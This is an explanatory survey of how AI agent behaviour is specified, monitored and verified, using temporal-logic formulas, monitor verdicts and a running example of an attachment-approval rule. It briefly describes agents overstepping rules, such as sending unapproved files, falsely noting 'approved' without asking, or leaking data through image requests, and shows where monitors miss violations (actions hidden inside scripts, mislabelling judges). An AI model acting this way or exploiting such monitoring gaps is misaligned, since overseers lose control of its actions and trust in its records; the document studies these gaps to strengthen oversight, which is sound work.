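# Specified, Monitored and Verified Properties of AI Agent Behaviour

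## What it means for behaviour to be specified, monitored or verified

An AI agent is a language model together with its prompt, tools, permissions and surrounding software, acting in an environment such as a file store or a company's mail system. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents as systems that can make decisions and act with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. Because agents can delete files, move money and send mail, the people who deploy them want some assurance about what they will and will not do. Many ways of providing that assurance come from formal methods, the part of computer science that states software requirements mathematically and then checks or proves that the software meets them. *Toward Safe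 LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 on specifying, verifying and enforcing the behaviour of agents built on large language models (LLMs).

Specifying an agent's behaviour means writing down a rule about it. Monitoring means checking the rule on the agent's runs as they happen, and verifying means proving that the rule holds for every run of some model of the system. These give different kinds of assurance, but people use the words loosely enough that readers can easily confuse them.

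### Agents, runs, traces and properties

An agent is defined here as more than its language model because no single body of source code determines what it does. In *Agents as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) describe an agent's "program" as scattered across prompts, tools, memories, policies and the logic that decides the next step, and add that the agent may rewrite some of these while it works. A model with a mail tool is a different agent from the same model without one, and a claim about one may not hold for the other.

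A *run* is one execution of an agent from start to finish. A *trace* is the recorded sequence of events in a run, such as messages, tool calls and results. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) defines an event more exactly as a record with an identifier, a source, a kind, a timestamp and some data, and a trace as a finite sequence of events in the order in which they reached the recorder. Older work uses the terms slightly differently. In *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008), a run can be infinite, and an execution is its finite, observable part.

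A trace always records only part of what happened, and the choice of what to record can change whether the trace satisfies a rule. Barke and Murali take the rule that nobody may acquire a resource twice without a release in between. An agent acquires a resource and then hands the work on it to a sub-agent. The same run can produce a trace that satisfies the rule or one that breaks it, depending on whether the recorder logs the parent agent's release before the sub-agent starts or after it finishes.

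A *property* is a condition that a run, or a set of runs, either satisfies or violates. If φ is a property of single runs, Sat(φ) denotes the set of all traces that satisfy it. Finkbeiner (2025) points out in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* that one cannot judge requirements on information flow from individual runs, because they concern how several runs relate. For instance, one can tell whether an agent's public answers depend on a secret file only by comparing runs in which the file differs. Conditions on how several runs relate are called hyperproperties.

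Suppose a firm gives an agent access to its documents and mail under one rule: the agent may send no attachment outside the firm unless a person has approved sending that attachment to that recipient. A partner approves sending a draft contract to a client's lawyer. If the agent sends the lawyer the draft and sends nothing else, the run satisfies the rule. The run violates the rule if the agent sends the draft to a bank, or sends the lawyer the firm's fee schedule instead. A run also violates the rule if the agent asks nobody and merely writes "approved" in its notes before sending, since a model's statement that an action is approved, as Ferrando puts it, "is not approval evidence". A run in which the agent sends nothing satisfies the rule, so perfect compliance does not show that the agent sent what it was asked to send.

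### What each claim ranges over

A property is *specified* when someone has written it down as a requirement on the agent. The requirement may be a line in the prompt, a clause in a company policy, or a formula in temporal logic (a formal language for statements about the order of events). Writing down a requirement does not show what the agent does in any actual run.

A property is *monitored* when a program called a monitor checks it against the agent's actual runs, during or after execution. The monitor reads a trace and reports whether the property holds, is violated or is still undecided. Leucker and Schallhart describe this as checking whether an observed trace *w* is in Sat(φ). Calling a property monitored is a claim only about the observed runs, and it doesn't imply that the property held in them. A property that is violated forty times a day is still monitored if the monitor correctly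 reports the violations.

A property φ is *verified* when someone has proved that it holds for every run of a stated model *M* of the system, under stated assumptions. This is a claim of inclusion, Runs(*M*) ⊆ Sat(φ), where Runs(*M*) is the set of all runs of *M* and Sat(φ) is the set of runs that satisfy φ. Leucker and Schallhart note that for nondeterministic finite automata, a simple kind of abstract machine, checking whether a single run is in the set (membership) is complete for NLOGSPACE, while checking inclusion is complete for PSPACE, a strictly larger complexity class.

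Verification takes more work than monitoring, but it also covers runs that nobody has seen. Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, a proposal for monitoring agents, acknowledges that monitoring, usually called runtime verification in technical writing, "cannot prove properties about unobserved paths". A proof does cover those paths, but only in the model of the system. Leucker, writing in *ERCIM News*, warns that a program verified in advance may still behave faultily when it runs, because of a compiler bug or because the environment differs from what its makers expected.

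The model may also deliberately leave out the agent's environment. In *Verifiable Autonomy*, Fisher and Dennis proved properties of a 36-plan program that makes the decisions for an unmanned aircraft. They state explicitly that they verify what the system chooses to do given its beliefs, rather than its effect on the world. A proof of that kind for the document agent would establish that it never chooses to send an attachment unless it believes an approval exists, but not that this belief is true.

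"Specified", "monitored" and "verified" each describe a relation between a property and some evidence: a text, a set of verdicts or a proof. A claim that an agent is "verified" is incomplete unless it names the property and the model. A firm's rule that its agent must never send an unapproved attachment could have all three statuses at once. The firm writes the rule into its policy, a monitor checks each day's outgoing mail for breaches, and an engineer proves that the workflow, as modelled, never breaks the rule. The monitor may still find a breach if someone later connects a calendar tool that emails files with its invitations, because the model doesn't include that tool.

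A property can also be true of an agent without being specified, monitored or verified. For example, an agent may never have written to a competitor, even though nobody required this, checks the logs for it or has proved it.

### Why none of the three implies another

If a firm puts the approval rule in the agent's prompt and does nothing more, the rule is specified but neither monitored nor verified. No program compares the agent's mail with a list of approvals, and no one has built a model to prove anything about. The agent may well follow the rule, but the firm has no systematic way to find out. Barke and Murali add that a prompt can state an obligation the agent has no means to meet. In their example, the prompt tells an agent to issue refunds, but none of its tools shows whether the returned item has arrived. The document agent would be in the same position if partners gave their approvals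 by telephone and nobody logged them. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), which proposes written contracts for company agents, pairs a contract that records what should have happened with a trace that records what did, and a firm with only the prompt lacks the trace.

Monitoring without a specification is less familiar, since engineers typically generate monitors from a written specification, as Leucker and Schallhart observe. But Ferrando's definition allows it. Ferrando defines a monitor as a set of internal states, a rule for updating the state on each observation and a rule for turning the state into a verdict. These rules may come from a specification, hand-written code or some other method of analysis.

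Suppose the firm's security team trains an anomaly detector on a month of the agent's mail to flag runs that look unusual. The detector checks, roughly, whether each run resembles that month's mail, but nobody has specified this property as a requirement for the agent. It will flag a harmless burst of approved mail at the end of the quarter and may pass an unapproved attachment that looks like the usual ones. If the agent was already leaking fee schedules during the training month, the detector will treat similar leaks as normal.

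Koohestani's AgentGuard comes close to monitoring behaviour without specifying it. It builds a probabilistic model of an agent from the agent's traces. In his illustration, an agent that repairs software bugs forms a hypothesis, then either searches the code base (75% probability) or looks for similar function calls (25%). These proportions describe what the agent does, and nobody required them. AgentGuard is not a pure example, because it also checks the learned model against properties that a developer has set out in a configuration file.

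A proof can also fail to verify the requirement because the property it proves is too weak. Suppose the engineer formalises the firm's rule as "no attachment leaves the firm unless a person has approved the recipient", and proves this for every run of the model. The proof may be correct. Call the property proved φ′ and the firm's own rule φ. Every run that satisfies φ satisfies φ′, but the run in which the client's lawyer receives the fee schedule satisfies φ′ and violates φ. The engineer has therefore verified φ′, which the firm never set as its requirement, and φ remains unverified.

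Barke and Murali describe a mail rule with a similar gap. It lets an agent answer a message it has read, provided the sender's address accepts replies. An agent that reads the message, leaks a password and then answers has complied, because the rule covers reading and sending mail but has no term for leaks. A proof also doesn't include a monitor, so it gives no warning if the real agent later departs from the engineer's model.

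### Enforced and tested

A property is *enforced* when a mechanism outside the language model upholds it by blocking or changing actions. It is *tested* when someone checks it on a chosen sample of runs, usually before deployment.

| Status of the property | What there is to show for it | Runs it concerns | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified | A written requirement | None in particular | Whether any run complies |
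| Monitored | Verdicts on traces | The actual runs observed | Runs nobody observed; harm done before the verdict |
| Verified | A proof | Every run of a model, under assumptions | Whether the real system matches the model |
| Enforced | A mechanism that refuses or changes actions | Runs whose relevant actions pass through the mechanism | Routes around the mechanism |
| Tested | Results on a chosen sample | The sample | Every other run |

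Monitoring, testing and enforcement are easy to confuse because, as *On the Expressiveness of some Runtime Validation Techniques* (Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier) notes, all three reach a verdict by observing a single execution. They differ in who chooses the execution and what follows from the verdict. A tester chooses the inputs, whereas a monitor takes whatever inputs the system receives, which is why Leucker and Schallhart call runtime verification a form of "passive testing".

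A monitor reports a breach, and an enforcement mechanism acts on that verdict. Dantas and colleagues use this distinction to classify their studies, and note that the papers commonly call both "runtime monitoring". A single system can do both. *VIGIL* (2026) has a policy language whose semantics define exactly when a run breaks a policy, and the system enforces those policies while the agent works.

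Enforcing a rule does not always require monitoring for it. A mail server that refuses every outgoing attachment enforces the rule that attachments need approval without checking for approval, but it also blocks approved attachments. The requirement that the mechanism sit outside the model excludes safety training, which Dantas and colleagues count as enforcement. Training changes the agent, but someone still has to monitor, test or prove what the changed agent does.

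### Other senses of "verify"

Engineers often use "verification" more broadly than the definition above. Leucker and Schallhart cite an IEEE standard under which verification comprises all techniques suitable for showing that a system satisfies its specification, and they count testing among these techniques. Under NASA's systems engineering guidance, a test, analysis, inspection or demonstration can serve as proof that a product meets each "shall" statement in its requirements. Fisher and Dennis reserve "formal verification" for mathematical proof or disproof, which is the narrower sense of "verified" used in the table.

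NASA also separates verification from *validation*, which concerns whether the product serves its intended purpose in its intended environment. *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits Barry Boehm (1984) with summarising validation as "am I building the right product?" and verification as "am I building the product right?" The proof that omits the attachment succeeds as verification but fails as validation. Even the full rule could fail validation. If partners click "approve" without opening the files, the agent can obey the rule on every run while client secrets leave the firm.

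People who build LLM systems often use "verifier" to mean another model that judges an agent's output. Of the 15 studies that Dantas and colleagues class under verification, nine use model checking, static analysis or theorem proving, two use an LLM as a critic, and four are benchmarks. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a more elaborate critic, in which a deterministic program coordinates six LLM roles that extract the claims from a completed run, turn them into obligations, run checks and review the evidence. On 445 traces from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark for agents, this system was more accurate than the strongest rival that used an LLM as verifier. In one case it kept an executable counterexample to a solution that had earned a reward despite violating the printed acceptance condition.

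By the definitions above, this is monitoring after the fact, with a monitor that can err. How far such a verdict can be trusted depends on what it is based on. *Grading the Graders* (2026) classifies verification schemes by who supplies the condition being checked. It puts a second LLM's answer at its lowest level because the same mechanism produces both models' errors. An executable counterexample is better evidence than a second model's opinion, since anyone can rerun it.

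In security work, verifying an agent usually means establishing its identity. Booth and colleagues ask how existing standards for identification, authentication and authorization could apply to agents, so that an access system can tell an agent from a human and link its actions to the person it acts for. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), now uses the term "SI agents", for super intelligence, and still invites comments. With a verified identity, the firm's mail server would know that a request came from the document agent on behalf of a named partner, but the agent could still send the fee schedule to the wrong lawyer. Authorization is closer to the approval rule, and Booth and colleagues also ask the public how an agent might prove its authority to perform a specific action.

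Cryptographers also use "verify" to mean proving that an AI system performed the claimed computation. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) says that one such method, TOPLOC, helps detect whether someone has swapped in a cheaper model but does not show whether the output is correct.

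## How a requirement is specified so that it can be checked

To turn the firm's approval rule from a line of policy into something a program can check, someone must decide which events in a run count as sending and approving, how those events must relate, and how the program can recognise them in a log. Barke and Murali list three components of a formal specification that correspond to these decisions: an abstract model of what the agent does, a logic for stating properties over that model, and a set of atomic predicates, which are the basic conditions that the formulas combine.

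### Choosing the events

Barke and Murali propose modelling an agent's execution as a log of events and leave the choice of events to whoever designs the checks. The approval rule needs only two kinds. The event send(r,h) records that the agent has sent a file with hash h to a recipient r outside the firm. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so editing the file changes its hash. The event approve(r,h) records that a person has approved sending that file to that recipient. A message that carries two files to three outside recipients produces six send events. The log omits searches, drafts and internal mail.

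Anything the log omits cannot affect the verdict, because two agents that produce the same log satisfy the same properties. This is why the mail rule misses a leaked password. The approval rule has the same weakness if the document agent can share a file by posting a link, since no send event records the link. Barke and Murali suggest reversing the default, so that the specification forbids every action it does not list. An agent permitted only to read and answer mail would then breach its specification by leaking anything. However, somebody must add each harmless new action to the list before the agent may use it.

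Even a strict list only helps with actions that are logged. *VIGIL* describes an agent that ran a script called secure_archive.py. The script wrote an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the source file, although the policy required an integrity check between the two steps. Because both steps happened inside the script, the log had no separate events for them, and the system missed the violation.

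The log must also describe each event in enough detail to check the requirement. The approval rule depends on the recipient and the file, which an agent can put in a mail tool's fields or in a shell command. VIGIL converts every tool call into an event with an action, named arguments, a status and a bounded record of the output, so that the same action is recorded the same way however the agent performs it. When its developers removed the step that recovers arguments from commands and scripts, the share of violating runs that VIGIL caught fell from 95.8% to 63.9%.

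Timing can change the verdict too, as it did when a parent agent handed a resource to a sub-agent. Suppose the document agent queues a message at 10:00, a partner approves the attachment at 10:05, and the server dispatches the message at 10:10. The run breaks the rule if "send" means the agent's call to the mail tool, but complies if it means the server's dispatch. The firm could reasonably choose either meaning, but it has to specify which one it intends. Barke and Murali conclude that the mapping from real executions to logs needs its own careful definition.

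### The approval rule as a formula

Once the firm has chosen its events, it can write the rule as

G ∀r,h ( send(r,h) → O approve(r,h) )

This is a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), the temporal logic of single runs, extended here with operators for the past and with variables for recipients and files. It is easiest to read from the inside out:

- approve(r,h) is true at an event if that event is a person's approval of file h for recipient r.
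- O, for "once", makes the condition true if approve(r,h) holds at the current event or held at some earlier one.
- The arrow → means "if … then". At an event that is not a send, the "if" part is false and the condition holds automatically.
- ∀r,h means "for every recipient r and every hash h". The same letters appear on both sides of the arrow, so an approval counts only if it matches the send in both respects.
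- G, for "globally", requires all of this at every event in the trace.

In words, whenever the agent sends a file outside the firm, a person has already approved that file for that recipient.

To check a trace e₁, …, eₙ, a program looks at each event of the form send(r,h) and searches the earlier events for a matching approve(r,h). In the trace approve(lawyer, draft), send(lawyer, draft), send(bank, draft), the second event passes because the first matches it, but the third fails because no earlier event approves the draft for the bank. VIGIL similarly turns rules of this form into one condition per event. In its main example, an agent processing video from a car's dashboard camera uses an unvalidated estimate of the camera's motion. This breaks the rule "validate an artifact before consuming it", which is written □(reqVal(x) ∧ consume(x) ⇒ ◇⁻valid(x)), where □ corresponds to G, ∧ means "and",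 and ◇⁻ means "at some earlier point".

A verdict of "violated" here depends on finding no approval in the log, so it is sound only if the log is complete. VIGIL explicitly assumes this and treats anything the log does not record as not having happened. If a partner approves by telephone and the approval is not logged, a compliant run is therefore judged a violation.

LTL is only one way to write such a rule. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks agents' plans and tool calls against formal rules, expresses airline policies without temporal operators. One rule requires that for every call cancelling a reservation there exists an earlier call that checked the same reservation and confirmed that the passenger had flown none of its flights. The approval rule fits this pattern directly, requiring that for every send there exists an earlier approval with the same r and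 h. Barke and Murali argue that expressive power should not decide between logics, because anyone who only wants to convey a property can use English. They give more weight to how well each logic supports automated reasoning and how hard it is to decide whether a property holds.

Writing the formula also exposes questions that the policy left open. As it stands, one approval covers any number of repeat sendings and never lapses. If partners may withdraw an approval, the firm needs an event revoke(r,h) and the formula

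G ∀r,h ( send(r,h) → ( ¬revoke(r,h) S approve(r,h) ) )

where ¬ means "not" and S means "since". The part in the inner brackets is true if a matching approval has occurred and no matching revocation has followed it. If each approval should count for a single sending, the checker must also pair every send with an approval of its own. Barke and Murali list a similar rule, under which an agent may not reuse a confirmation token, and suggest session types for it, a formalism for describing protocols.

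### Permissions, budgets and beliefs

The same method applies to many other requirements, though they need different logics and different records. The table gives a selection from Barke and Murali's list, with an added column for what someone would have to record to check each property.

| Property | Logic that Barke and Murali suggest | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| A sub-agent holds no capability that its parent lacked when it created the sub-agent | Permission logics | Both agents' capabilities at that moment |
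| No external message derives from a source labelled confidential | Information-flow types or logics | Labels on sources, and the origin of each message's content |
| Spending on tool calls stays within the remaining budget | Trace logics with counting or arithmetic | The cost of each call |
| The probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most ε | Probabilistic temporal logics | A model that assigns probabilities to runs |
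| Before an irreversible action, the agent's justification follows from earlier plans in the trace | Epistemic logics, which deal with knowledge and belief | The plans and the justification |
| The agent gives up a belief after seeing evidence against it | Dynamic epistemic logics | The agent's beliefs and the evidence it has seen |

Barke and Murali found the properties about permissions, confidential sources, budgets and probabilities in existing work on agent reliability, but they describe the two about justification and belief as partly or wholly speculative. These two are hard to check partly because a log of tool calls doesn't record what an agent believes, so they check whether the claim behind an action follows from the recorded history. For example, if a customer wants a keyboard with "clicky switches", the agent may order a product only after a trusted tool response, and not just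 the agent's own messages, has established that the product's switches are clicky.

### Predicates that a fallible model must judge

A program can decide send(r,h) and approve(r,h) by looking in the log. Other conditions require judgement. Suppose the firm exempts routine correspondence from approval. The formula becomes

G ∀r,h ( send(r,h) ∧ ¬routine(h) → O approve(r,h) )

and something has to decide whether a file is routine. Barke and Murali give the examples of "rotten food" for a cooking agent and "busy intersection" for an autonomous vehicle. Recent systems handle such predicates by asking a language model to judge them on the trace, or by having a model write a short program that does so.

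The rest of the formula remains exact, but the verdict can be no more reliable than the judge's labels. If the judge labels the firm's fee schedule as routine, the agent can send it to anyone and still pass the check. If the judge mislabels 2% of sensitive files, the rule does not protect those files, however carefully an engineer wrote its temporal part. A language model may also label the same file differently on two occasions, so the same trace can pass one check and fail another.

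Part of the difficulty is that these predicates have no fixed meaning. Barke and Murali point out that what counts as a busy intersection differs between rush hour and 2 a.m., and between a city and a small town. They suggest giving such predicates probabilities, or rules that new evidence can revise. The predicates also constrain one another. For example, food cannot be both rotten and safe to eat, but a model that judges the two questions separately may answer yes to both. Barke and Murali describe these fallible predicates as "cheap to evaluate but difficult to trust" and know of no general framework for reasoning with them.

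The firm can sometimes avoid using the judge by replacing routine(h) with a condition that a program can check, such as whether a letter is on a list of standard letters. Partners would then have to approve some harmless letters that aren't on the list, but two people checking the same log would always reach the same verdict.

### What prose specifications fix and what they leave open

Most requirements on agents exist only as prose in system prompts, company policies, and developers' descriptions of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Some of this prose is already close to a formula. For example, the software company Databricks instructs agents to stop if its command-line tool is missing or older than version 0.292.0. VIGIL translates this into a precedence rule that requires a successful version check before every Databricks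 command.

Customer-service policies also contain many rules of this kind. He and colleagues formalised the policies for an airline benchmark, a retail benchmark and a set of file and document tasks as 24, 33 and 41 formulas, which took a few hours per policy. A language model drafted the formulas, and the researchers then compared them with the policy clause by clause. They aimed to cover every rule about actions that change the environment's state, such as writing to a database, if compliance could be checked from the record of tool calls. These criteria would exclude a clause about the agent's tone.

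Prose can also have gaps or contradictions that only become apparent when someone tries to check it. VIGIL's developers found that instructions from NVIDIA for submitting computing jobs set no limit on retries, and an agent kept resubmitting jobs after failures. In a bundle of instructions from Cloudflare, a worked example broke the bundle's own rule about handling secrets. Translating the bundle into logic cannot show whether the company meant the rule or the example. Barke and Murali see a similar problem in system prompts with directives like "resolve the issue", which do not specify what evidence is enough, which tools the agent may use or what needs approval.

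The Model Spec is much broader than any of these. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update to it on 18 August 2026 that, among other changes, clarified how models should treat false or unsupported premises. The Spec handles conflicts between instructions mainly by ranking their sources. Since September 2025 the order, from highest to lowest, has been root, system, developer, user and guideline, where root covers the parts of the Spec that nobody can override in a conversation. If the firm, as developer, puts the approval rule in the agent's prompt and a partner, as user, tells the agent to skip approval once, the firm's rule takes precedence.

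OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, from defaults, which they can. It also explains how the Spec resolves some conflicts between its principles. For example, a model should be warm, but not by telling white lies.

Elsewhere the Spec leaves the decision to judgement. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) acknowledges that the Spec's overarching goals are too broad to dictate specific actions when they conflict. For agents, OpenAI lists considerations such as avoiding irreversible actions and keeping actions proportionate to the task, and asks the model to balance them against finishing the task quickly and well. Sending a contract is irreversible, for example, but a document agent that never sent one would be useless. The list does not determine how long the agent should hesitate, so two careful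 readers could disagree about whether a particular run complied.

OpenAI defends this by arguing that no short rule could settle what counts as "helpful and safe", because that depends on context and on contested values. It still wants the rules to be firm enough that one reader can write an answer to a realistic prompt and another can recognise it as clearly following or breaking them, with some room for judgement in borderline cases. The Spec therefore includes pairs of compliant and non-compliant answers. In one pair, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company; the compliant answer provides the plan, and the non-compliant one insists on an ethical justification. Such pairs settle the cases they describe and guide readers on similar ones, but they do not provide a procedure for deciding every case.

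OpenAI also states that the Spec covers the model but not other parts of the product, such as memory and monitoring. A firm that adopted it would still need its own requirements for the agent's tools and permissions.

### Translating prose into logic

Since few people can write temporal logic, researchers have tried to have language models translate requirements into it. The models produce well-formed formulas far more often than correct ones. Two plausible mistranslations of the approval rule show how this happens. One replaces O with F, which means "at this event or some later one":

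G ∀r,h ( send(r,h) → F approve(r,h) )

The other loses the connection between the approval and the file:

G ∀r,h ( send(r,h) → O ∃r′,h′ approve(r′,h′) )

Here ∃r′,h′ means "for some recipient and some hash", so a single approval of anything permits everything. Both formulas are grammatical, and each holds on some runs and fails on others, so the mistakes show up only on particular runs.

| Run | Correct rule | Approval may come later | Any approval will do |
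|---|---|---|---|
| approve(lawyer, draft), then send(lawyer, draft) | Satisfied | Violated | Satisfied |
| approve(lawyer, draft), then send(bank, draft) | Violated | Violated | Satisfied |
| send(bank, draft), then approve(bank, draft) | Violated | Satisfied | Violated |

*Planetarium* (2024) provides an early measurement of the gap between specifications that seem correct and those that are. The benchmark tests the translation of descriptions of planning problems into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard input format for planning software. GPT-4o produced valid and seemingly correct PDDL 94.4% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations were actually correct. Dantas and colleagues report a range of 24.8% to 34.2% for correct translations on this benchmark and call specification the bottleneck of the whole field. Planetarium is limited evidence for such a broad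 claim, because it covers three simple planning domains, such as stacking blocks, and contains no temporal rules.

Later studies do test temporal logic and find the same gap. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tested GPT-4o on 112 requirements from two real aerospace systems. Without worked examples, the model translated 49 of them (44%) correctly. It was good at identifying individual conditions but poor at combining them, especially where the wording only implied the timing. The paper calls translations that are well-formed but wrong "silent failures". Unlike a malformed formula, which stops the checking software at once, they let it go on to check or even prove the wrong rule.

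*LTLGuard* (2026) shows that software can correct the grammar of formulas more fully than their meaning. It restricts a small open model to grammatical output and supplies it with relevant examples. In the full configuration, Mistral-7B's share of well-formed formulas rose from 10.0% to 92.8%, and its share of correct formulas rose from 7.1% to 38.5%. The larger Mistral-Nemo-12B reached 67.1% correct with the same share of well-formed formulas.

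*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) adds automatic checks that a formula is satisfiable and non-trivial. Of its outputs, 86.2% passed every check, but only 27.8% had the intended meaning, so about two thirds or more of the formulas that passed were wrong. For the general-purpose models in the same comparison, at most 15.4% of outputs had the intended meaning.

The percentages are not comparable across these studies because each used its own requirements. They also provide little evidence about the best current models, because GPT-4o and the general-purpose models compared with NeuroNL2LTL date from 2024. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

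VIGIL uses a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, to draft its rules. The model may refer only to actions and values that appear in the run, and the system reports any clause that it cannot express in those terms. The drafted rules can still get the meaning wrong. One specification restricted a rule to bulk calendar changes. The resulting formula was again well formed, but it left out the "bulk" condition, so the monitor flagged an agent for moving a single appointment. This is one case and does not establish an error rate.

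Measuring whether a translation is correct is itself difficult. LTLGuard compares each formula with a reference and accepts any logically equivalent version, which works when both use the same predicates. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) studies formulas about what groups of agents can bring about. A correct translation of this kind may name the groups or conditions differently from the reference, so the paper's scores depend on a language model's judgement of whether each translation that doesn't match the reference exactly has the same meaning.

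For a firm with a few dozen rules, the practical safeguard is to have someone who knows the policy check the formulas. He and colleagues did this before their experiments, but when they audited the results, they still had to correct some wrongly encoded rules and add missing ones. The reviewer doesn't need to be fluent in logic if an engineer supplies short runs like those in the table above. For each run, a partner can say whether the draft should have gone to the bank, and a program can compare that answer with the formula's result.

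A correct formula defines what counts as a violation but doesn't show whether the agent commits any. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target, usually set zero to three months ahead of its models' present behaviour, and measures compliance separately with a test suite described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). Behaviour can vary widely between models under the same specification. An airline benchmark by He and colleagues gave four models the same tools and written policy, with nothing to enforce the policy. Claude Opus 4.6 committed no violation in 82% of the 50 tasks, GPT-5.4-mini in 64%, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 58% each.

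## Which properties a single run can settle

A checker with a correct formula and a complete log may still be unable to determine whether an agent has complied. The answer may depend on what the agent does next, on what it would have done in a different run, or on facts that the log doesn't record.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists divide properties by how a run can violate them. A safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens, and a liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually does. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) gives the safety property that an agent should never hold two conflicting commitments at once, and the liveness property that it should eventually respond to every high-priority request. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) sets the rule "always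 verify identity before account access" for a financial compliance agent. This is also a safety property, and the bad thing is an account access with no earlier identity check.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, and if a program stops, they repeat its last state forever. Let P be the set of executions that satisfy a property, and let σᵢ be the first i states of an execution σ. P is a safety property if, for every σ,

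σ ∉ P → ∃i ∀β ( σᵢβ ∉ P )

In words, every execution that violates the property reaches a point after which no continuation β can repair it. The approval rule is such a property. If the agent sends the draft to the bank without approval, a partner's approval a minute later does not undo the breach.

A property P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states α has some continuation β such that αβ ∈ P. For example, "the agent eventually replies" is a liveness property. No finite part of a run can refute it, because the agent could still reply however long the customer has waited.

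Many requirements combine safety and liveness, such as "settle the claim without paying more than the policy limit". Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety property contains all executions that never reach a point at which P becomes impossible. The liveness property contains all executions in P and all executions that reach such a point. Only executions in P belong to both. The second set is a liveness property because any finite sequence either has a continuation in P or has already made P impossible, and in both cases some continuation is in the set.

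A deadline turns a requirement to reply eventually into a safety property. Suppose an agent must answer each customer within 24 hours, and a message arrives at 9:00 on Monday. If the agent has not answered by 9:00 on Tuesday, it has broken the rule, and no later reply can undo that. The checker needs a clock to detect the violation, because a missing reply leaves no entry in the log of the agent's messages. The deadline also makes the requirement stricter, since an agent that replies after 25 hours meets the original requirement but violates the new one.

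The software newsletter Computer Things says that a system satisfies all safety properties if it does nothing. This is true of prohibitions but not of the 24-hour rule, which an idle agent breaks.

### Verdicts on an unfinished run

A monitor that reads a run as it happens has only a finite beginning of it. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define three verdicts for a property φ after a finite trace u:

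- true, if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ;
- false, if no infinite continuation of u satisfies φ;
- inconclusive, or undecided, in all other cases.

The approval rule gives these verdicts on a run of four events:

| Event | Verdict after it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| approve(lawyer, draft) | Undecided | The agent has sent nothing, but it may yet send something unapproved |
| send(lawyer, draft) | Undecided | The approval matches, but a later send may lack one |
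| send(bank, draft) | False | Nobody has approved the draft for the bank |
| approve(bank, draft) | False | The approval came after the send |

The verdict "false" is permanent, so the monitor can stop there. The monitor can never return "true" for this rule. After a million approved sends, the verdict is still "undecided" because the next send may be unapproved. Bauer and colleagues observe that monitoring could confirm such a rule only over an endless run. Every violation of a safety property shows up at some finite point, so an endless run that never reached "false" would satisfy the property.

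A monitor can confirm a few safety properties during a run. If the rule is that the agent's first action must be an identity check, the first action settles whether the agent complied. The monitor can also report "true" on a condition about a single file, such as "the agent does not send the draft to the lawyer until a partner approves sending it", because nothing the agent does after the approval can break that condition. The full approval rule covers every recipient and every file, so a single approval is not enough to confirm it.

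The verdict also changes if the log records that the run has ended. A finished run with no unapproved send satisfies the approval rule, and a finished run with an unanswered message violates the rule that the agent eventually replies. However, a log may also stop because the agent crashed or is waiting for a customer. A firm whose agent runs continuously has to decide where one run ends and the next begins before it can read its logs this way.

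Some properties, such as "the agent eventually answers every request", stay undecided on every unfinished run. After any finite trace, the agent might answer every request, or it might receive one more and never answer it. Bauer and colleagues call a trace "ugly" when no continuation can lead the monitor to a verdict of true or false, and every finite trace is ugly for this property.

In the journal version of their paper, Bauer and colleagues point out that a log usually records only part of a system's state, so an apparent loop in the log does not show that the system will repeat itself forever. An agent that has checked its mailbox 500 times in the same way may have a hidden counter that makes it reply on the next check.

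They also reject the common belief that monitoring is useful only for safety properties. One of their formulas, applied to an agent, requires that it either only read or draft until a person approves its work, or only read forever. A monitor can confirm that a run satisfies this rule when the person approves, or that it violates the rule when the agent deletes something before approval. The rule is still not a safety property, because an agent that drafts forever without approval violates it, and no finite part of the run proves the violation.

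### Properties that compare runs

All these properties are conditions on a single run, and a system has such a property if every one of its runs satisfies it. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives examples of requirements that do not fit this form, such as a mean response time below one second over all runs. A run with a ten-second delay may be acceptable if such delays are rare, so judging it requires knowing the response times of the other runs.

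Let T be the set of all traces a system can produce. The system satisfies an ordinary property P if T ⊆ P. A hyperproperty **H** is a set of *sets* of traces, and the system satisfies it if T ∈ **H**, meaning that T as a whole is one of the allowed sets.

The requirement that an agent's output must not depend on an untrusted document is a hyperproperty. Suppose the document agent reads a supplier's web page while drafting a recommendation, and the page is supposed to have no influence. In its simplest form, the requirement is that for all runs t and t′ in T, if the task and all trusted inputs are the same in both, then the recommendation is the same in both. If the agent recommends supplier A after reading a page that praises A, that run alone does not show whether the page influenced the recommendation, since A may also have had the lowest price. Checking this requires a second run with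 a page that praises B and everything else unchanged. If the agent switches to B, the requirement is violated. If it recommends A again, the new page did not change the recommendation, but another page might.

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) uses a similar comparison to detect a leak. Two runs of an agent have the same email but different data, and the agent requests a different image in each. Either request could look harmless on its own. But a reference agent that keeps to its original plan requests the same image both times, so the choice of image reveals something about the data. The leak remains even when a list restricts which domains the agent may contact.

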